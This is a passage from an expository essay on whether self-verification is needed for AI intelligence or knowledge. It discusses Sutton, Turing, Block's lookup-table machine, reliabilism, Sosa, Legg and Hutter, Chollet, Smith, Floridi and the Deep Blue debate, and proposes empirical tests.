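The number α controls how fast the program learns. Suppose the program estimates its chance of winning at 60 per cent, and a turn later at 45 per cent. If α is 0.1, it lowers the earlier estimate to 58.5 per cent. After the last move, the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) replaces the next estimate. Over many games, the results correct the estimates for earlier and earlier positions.

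Programmers still had to specify the consequences of each move for both programs. That works for a board game, but not for everyday questions such as whether a colleague will be in her office or how long the drive to work will take. Sutton complained that AI systems almost always relied on people to enter such knowledge accurately.

Sutton (2001) explained that designers tended to leave out ways for a system to check its knowledge because storing a fact is easier than confirming it. Recording that a book is on the table takes one line, but confirming it involves seeing the book and perhaps picking it up. A program that only labels pictures as chairs depends on people to identify its mistakes, whereas a robot that can try to sit down and measure whether it succeeded can correct its own classification of seats. Robots at the time could usually carry out an action but had no test of whether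 it had worked, so one that mistook a gap for a doorway and failed to get through would make the same mistake again.

Sutton's reasons were practical. In another note from that week, he argued that a system too dependent on manual tuning cannot grow beyond what a few programmers can hold in their heads (Sutton, 2001). He was thinking of projects such as CYC, a database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand.

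Language models have partly contradicted this forecast. They contain far more facts than CYC, and nobody entered those facts one at a time. But the people who wrote the training text had done much of the checking, and the models also learned those people's misconceptions. Sutton's expectation that systems without their own checks would be unreliable has held up better.

Sutton used "itself" to mean that a system does the checking without a person's help. TD-Gammon learned from the results of games, and the robot would learn from whether a chair held it. Both are external verification, like a check by Lean's kernel, because the result depends on something other than the system's own judgment. A language model that rereads its own proof is closer to literal self-verification, but it has less to check the proof against. Sutton's principle therefore does not support making a system the final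 judge of its own answers.

### Can a purely generative system make discoveries?

In a 2026 talk called "AI Creativity and Discovery", Sutton applied a similar argument to generative AI. He claimed that systems trained only to imitate examples, including language models and image generators, cannot make genuine discoveries. He called the claim "new and possibly controversial", according to The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026).

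The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his argument that discovery requires variation (producing different ideas), evaluation (finding out which are good) and selective retention (keeping the good ones). According to Sutton, a generative system produces plenty of variation but cannot tell which of its new ideas are good, so it loses the good ones. He accepted that imitation can be very useful in work such as summarising, where novelty would be a fault.

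The evaluation may come from a person who picks the best of several images, or from a test with a clear result, such as a checkmate, a valid formal proof or a program that runs. Sutton therefore counts several existing systems as capable of true discovery, including AlphaGo, which plays Go; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs; and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

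Evaluating ideas and keeping the good ones helps a system make discoveries for the same reason that checking each step helps on a long task. If a proof needs ten original steps, and a system has a 1 per cent chance of producing each one, it will need about 10²⁰ attempts on average to produce all ten at once. It will need only about 1,000 if something confirms each correct step and the system keeps it. This calculation assumes that each step can be checked separately, which is rarely true of the hardest problems.

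The Context accepts the core of Sutton's argument but claims that his own examples undermine his verdict on language models. Claude Code, for instance, is a language model connected to tools. Developers also now train models with reinforcement learning on checked results, which combines variation, evaluation and selective retention, so few of the leading models are purely generative in Sutton's sense.

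This reply is strongest when applied to training. As The Decoder interprets him, Sutton is criticizing models that do not evaluate their output while running. A model trained on checked results may still answer a new question without evaluating its answer, unless it has also learned to judge its own work, as DeepSeek's model did with contest proofs.

Sceptics of the reply argue that such training mostly makes a model more likely to give good answers it could already give occasionally. That alone does not rule out discovery, because selection always works on variants that have already appeared. Discovery depends on whether the retained answers make possible further answers that the original model would not have reached in any practical number of attempts.

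OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts do not settle the dispute, because outsiders cannot tell how much of the evaluation the model did. It is also unclear how well the approach works on problems without a definite test of success.

### Turing on infallibility

In February 1947, the mathematician Alan Turing gave a lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a computer he was designing. Near the end, he discussed an argument that no machine could be intelligent because there are questions in logic that no machine can always answer correctly. The lecture is reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004).

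Suppose, for example, someone claims that a program H always correctly predicts whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. A programmer can then write a program D that runs H on D's own code. D is written to run forever if H predicts that it will stop, and to stop if H predicts that it will run forever. H must therefore give a wrong answer about D or no answer.

Turing considered the argument that a human mathematician faced with such a problem would look for new methods and ought to reach a decision eventually. He asked for "fair play" for the machine, which could give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also make blunders when they try new methods, and people readily give them another chance. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems set no limit on the intelligence of a machine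 that does not claim to be infallible.

A sound checker is compatible with Turing's argument as long as the system may leave a question unanswered. For example, a program that searches for proofs and prints only those that Lean's kernel accepts will never print a wrong one if the kernel has no faults, but it will also never answer some questions.

In the same lecture, Turing planned for the ACE to check its own work. Its programs would frequently test whether quantities that should be equal were equal, and if a test failed, the machine would stop and display which one. He also considered estimating a calculation's error by repeating it with different random rounding, an early method similar to today's consistency tests. He thought this would waste machine time and leave much in doubt, so it could help but not replace the mathematician who proved a limit on the error.

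But Turing did not cite these checks as evidence of intelligence. He thought people would have to accept that a machine showed intelligence if it altered its own instructions until it worked in ways its designers had not foreseen, like a pupil who learns from a master and then adds much of his own.

In 1950 Turing distinguished two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine do something it was not designed to do. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine's output, as people interpret it, is false. A machine that repeatedly types "0 = 1" makes errors of conclusion, but it may have no fault. Turing expected any machine that generalizes from examples to make errors of conclusion. He added that what a machine learns cannot be completely certain, because the machine could not then unlearn it.

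A language model that invents someone's birthday makes an error of conclusion, since the computer has carried out every calculation as intended. Tests like those Turing planned for the ACE can catch a broken component or a badly written program, but they can't catch a wrong birthday, because the system needs a record to compare its answer with. Sutton's principle mainly concerns errors of conclusion, so these tests would not satisfy it.

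### Is reliability enough?

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a system that always gave good answers would not necessarily be intelligent. He started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Like any checker, the judge in this test can make two kinds of mistake, rejecting an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical or accepting an unintelligent one. Block's example of the second mistake is a very short program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist. It looked for key words, so if the user mentioned their father, it responded with a stock question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

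To set aside these mistakes, Block supposed that somebody had found a fair definition of a sensible reply. He then considered the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything a person might type. His counterexample is a machine that works as follows:

1. Before the test, programmers write out every sensible conversation that could fit into the time allowed.
2. The judge types a remark, and the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it.
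3. The machine types the next line of that conversation.
4. After each further remark, the machine looks for a stored conversation that matches everything so far, and again types the next line.

Wikipedia's *Blockhead (thought experiment)* explains that the machine's list of replies is possible in principle because there are only finitely many grammatical sentences to choose from. Nobody could build the machine, because if a judge made 20 remarks and chose each from only 1,000 possibilities, it would need replies for 10⁶⁰ conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Block needed it only to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. Since the machine would always reply sensibly but only by looking up its replies, he concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers.

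Block thought that a system could be intelligent without working like a human brain. He imagined Martians who behave just as people do but process information differently, and he thought it would be prejudice to call them unintelligent. But he also thought that some internal processes, such as look-up in a list, rule out intelligence.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but he attributes this to the nature of its linguistic behaviour rather than to its internal processing. He compares the machine to a man who courts someone with good poetry but is only repeating what a friend whispers to him.

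A system that replies from stored conversations could answer "Are you sure?" by convincingly describing a check that never happened. Its talk about checking is therefore no better evidence of intelligence than its other replies. The same caution applies when a language model writes "let me check".

Genuine checking is not enough to make a system intelligent either. A program could list every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and send each one to Lean's kernel until the kernel accepts one as a proof of the required theorem. It would have no way to tell which approaches were promising, and for most interesting theorems it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. Few people would call this program intelligent, even though everything it printed would have passed a check.

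### Is reliability necessary?

People are the standard example of intelligence, but they are far from perfectly reliable. The human graders in Huang, Tang and colleagues' study passed some seriously flawed proofs, and nobody would conclude from this that they lacked intelligence.

People also know many things they have never verified. Most people know their date of birth only from their parents and official records, since they cannot remember the event. Sutton's principle is more plausible as a claim about whole systems, including societies, because somebody recorded the birth at the time and others can consult the record if a doubt arises. But if a language model may also rely on what others have checked, it does not have to verify each fact itself.

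An intelligent system must be at least somewhat reliable, since a person whose answers were no better than chance on every subject would show no sign of intelligence. How reliable it must be depends on the task. A scientist whose ideas fail nine times out of ten may be brilliant if experiments expose the failures, but a pilot whose decisions failed that often would be dangerous.

### What philosophers require for knowledge

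Philosophers disagree about whether people need to be able to check their beliefs to know things. Alvin Goldman argued for reliabilism in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, such as good eyesight in daylight. By "reliable", Goldman meant that the process usually produces true beliefs, which is closer to accuracy than to consistency. On this view, the believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. A common example is the professional who sorts newly hatched chicks by sex very accurately but cannot explain how.

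Goldman added that a belief formed by a reliable method is still unjustified if the believer had another reliable method available that would have led them to give it up. Suppose a language model that usually does arithmetic correctly in its text gets one sum wrong while connected to a calculator. Using the calculator would have changed its answer, so by Goldman's condition its confidence in that answer would be unjustified, however good its usual record. Reliabilists therefore do not require a system to check everything, but they can fault it for ignoring a good check that was available.

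Reliabilists have difficulty saying which process produced a belief. Steady, the imaginary refund system, decides 60 per cent of all requests correctly, but all its mistakes involve partly used tickets. Its process is poor if we describe it as "deciding refunds" but perfect if we describe it as "deciding refunds on unused tickets". Philosophers call this the generality problem, and people who test AI systems face it whenever they choose which tasks to average over.

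Ernest Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge from reflective knowledge. Animal knowledge is a true belief that comes from the believer's skill, as when an arrow hits its target through the archer's skill rather than a lucky gust of wind. Reflective knowledge also requires some perspective on that belief and how good it is. In *Knowing Full Well* (2011), Sosa describes a hunter who must both choose which shots to take and shoot accurately. A system that answers only when its chance of success is high enough faces the same choice. A model that answers accurately but cannot judge when to answer would have at most animal knowledge.

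Hilary Kornblith argues, against Sosa, that reflective knowledge is neither superior to animal knowledge nor a separate kind. He sees reflection as one more mental process, with faults of its own. Perrine, in *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge*, defends Sosa against both objections. For AI systems, researchers can measure whether reviewing an answer helps. Reviewing its own answers lowered GPT-4's accuracy on school arithmetic in 2023, which supports Kornblith's warning, but better-trained checkers have since done well on harder mathematics. Review is valuable when it is good at separating right answers from wrong ones, and Kornblith could accept that.

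In *From task structures to world models* (2024), the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul grant language models instrumental knowledge, the ability to do certain tasks. People also have what Yildirim and Paul call worldly knowledge, which they connect with structured mental models of how things in the world are arranged and affect one another. A language model may recover some worldly knowledge, and they suggest the amount depends on a trade-off between the resources a world model requires and the demands of the task.

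A system trained on many sets of directions through a city may reproduce good routes without anything like a map. If a bridge closes, a system with an internal map can remove the bridge and work out a new route. It can also detect when a proposed route crosses the river where there is no bridge. A world model such as this map gives a system something besides its own text to check its answers against, though Paul and Yildirim do not make self-verification a condition of knowledge.

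### Criteria for engineered systems

AI researchers have tried to define intelligence in ways that apply to any machine. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version, an environment is a program that sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. The agent's intelligence is

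Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ. V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can find K(μ) in every case.

Legg and Hutter's formula depends only on what the agent does. Self-verification raises the score if it prevents mistakes that reduce reward, and lowers it if it wastes opportunities. An agent that got the same rewards without checking would count as equally intelligent. Block's machine, a lookup table, would score poorly because it can only converse. A larger table that covered more environments would score higher, and looking up its actions would not count against it.

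François Chollet rejected this emphasis on performance in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from those it has already met. Block's machine has all its skill built in and acquires no more, so it would have no intelligence by this measure, however well it conversed.

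Chollet does not require self-verification either, but it is useful on his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. It can check a proposed rule on the example pairs before using it. A wrong rule can pass this check, because several rules may fit the examples and give different results on the new grid. But the check still lets the solver discard many wrong rules without more examples, which is the kind of efficiency Chollet wants to measure.

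In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith sets a more demanding standard. He distinguishes reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgment, which is deliberate thought that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. A system with judgment would understand that its descriptions are about a real world, and it would hold itself answerable to that world when its descriptions don't match it.

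An ordinary checker would not satisfy Smith, because a program that compares an answer with a specification is still reckoning, even if it is part of the system that produced the answer. Judgment would also involve noticing that the specification is wrong or does not fit the case, which engineers call validation. A refund system with judgment might recognise that a rule written for holidaymakers makes no sense for a passenger travelling to a funeral.

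The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks it is a mistake to look for intelligence in AI systems. In a 2023 paper on ChatGPT and similar models, he describes AI as agency without intelligence. In his view, engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. A dishwasher cleans plates well without understanding them, partly because people have built a suitable environment around it. On this account, a system's inability to verify its answers is not a failure of intelligence, and people have to arrange suitable checks around the system and take responsibility for what it does.

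### The dispute over Deep Blue

Deep Blue's victory had already set off a similar public argument. The computer scientist Drew McDermott wrote in *The New York Times* in May 1997 that saying Deep Blue does not think about chess is like saying an aeroplane does not fly because it does not flap its wings. Chess players cannot observe most of what happens in their own brains, so their impression that they do not calculate as Deep Blue does is weak evidence. McDermott credited the machine with only a little intelligence, though, because it could do nothing except play chess.

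The philosopher John Searle argued in a 1999 article in *The New York Review of Books* that the chess computer Deep Blue manipulated symbols that meant nothing to it. People used the symbols to stand for pieces and moves, but they could have used them to stand for something else. Searle thought the real contest had been between Kasparov and the engineers who built the machine.

More self-verification would not have changed Searle's mind, because to him a program that tests its own moves or scoring is only manipulating more symbols. For McDermott, such a test could be part of thinking, as it is when a player looks for the opponent's best reply before moving.

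Sutton's account of Deep Blue bears on one part of Searle's argument. People tuned the program's scoring function, so they deserved much of the credit for its judgement of positions. This is less true of AlphaZero, which learned to score chess positions by playing against itself and developed its own style. Its engineers supplied the rules and the learning method but could not have supplied its chess knowledge. Searle's claim about the meaning of symbols, however, applies equally to both programs.

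### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

McDermott and Searle disagreed about what counts as thinking, or about whether the machine understood anything, and no record of its play could show which of them was right. They could have watched the same game and predicted the same next move. Block deliberately built this problem into his example, a machine that gives the same sort of replies as an intelligent person for as long as the test lasts. Floridi could likewise accept every score Legg and Hutter gave a system and still not call it intelligent.

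If Sutton is right about generative AI, a model trained only to imitate text should be poor at picking out its own correct discoveries. Researchers could test this by asking such a model to attempt open problems and rank its answers, then marking the answers with a sound checker. If the new and correct answers ranked near the top much more often than by chance, the model would be doing the evaluation that Sutton thinks it lacks. Researchers could also compare the model with a copy trained further on checked results.

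His older principle predicts that a system with no way to test its knowledge will keep making the same mistakes until people correct it. To test this, researchers could close a road in a simulated city and count how often an agent tries it again after failing to get through. Chollet's account predicts that when two systems are equally good at a familiar task, the one that needed far less practice will usually do better on an unfamiliar task. A system with the world model that Paul and Yildirim describe should need fewer new examples after the road closes than one that has only learned to reproduce directions.

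Smith's view is harder to test. It suggests that systems without judgment will keep using a method when it no longer fits the situation. The agents in DMAIC-Bench often did this, but GPT-6 Astra did it much less once the instructions said that stopping for a good reason counted as finishing the task. Smith could reply that obeying such an instruction is different from caring whether the analysis is valid. Researchers can test for that difference if he can name something that a system with judgment would do and an obedient one would not. Otherwise, this dispute is also about what to call the system.
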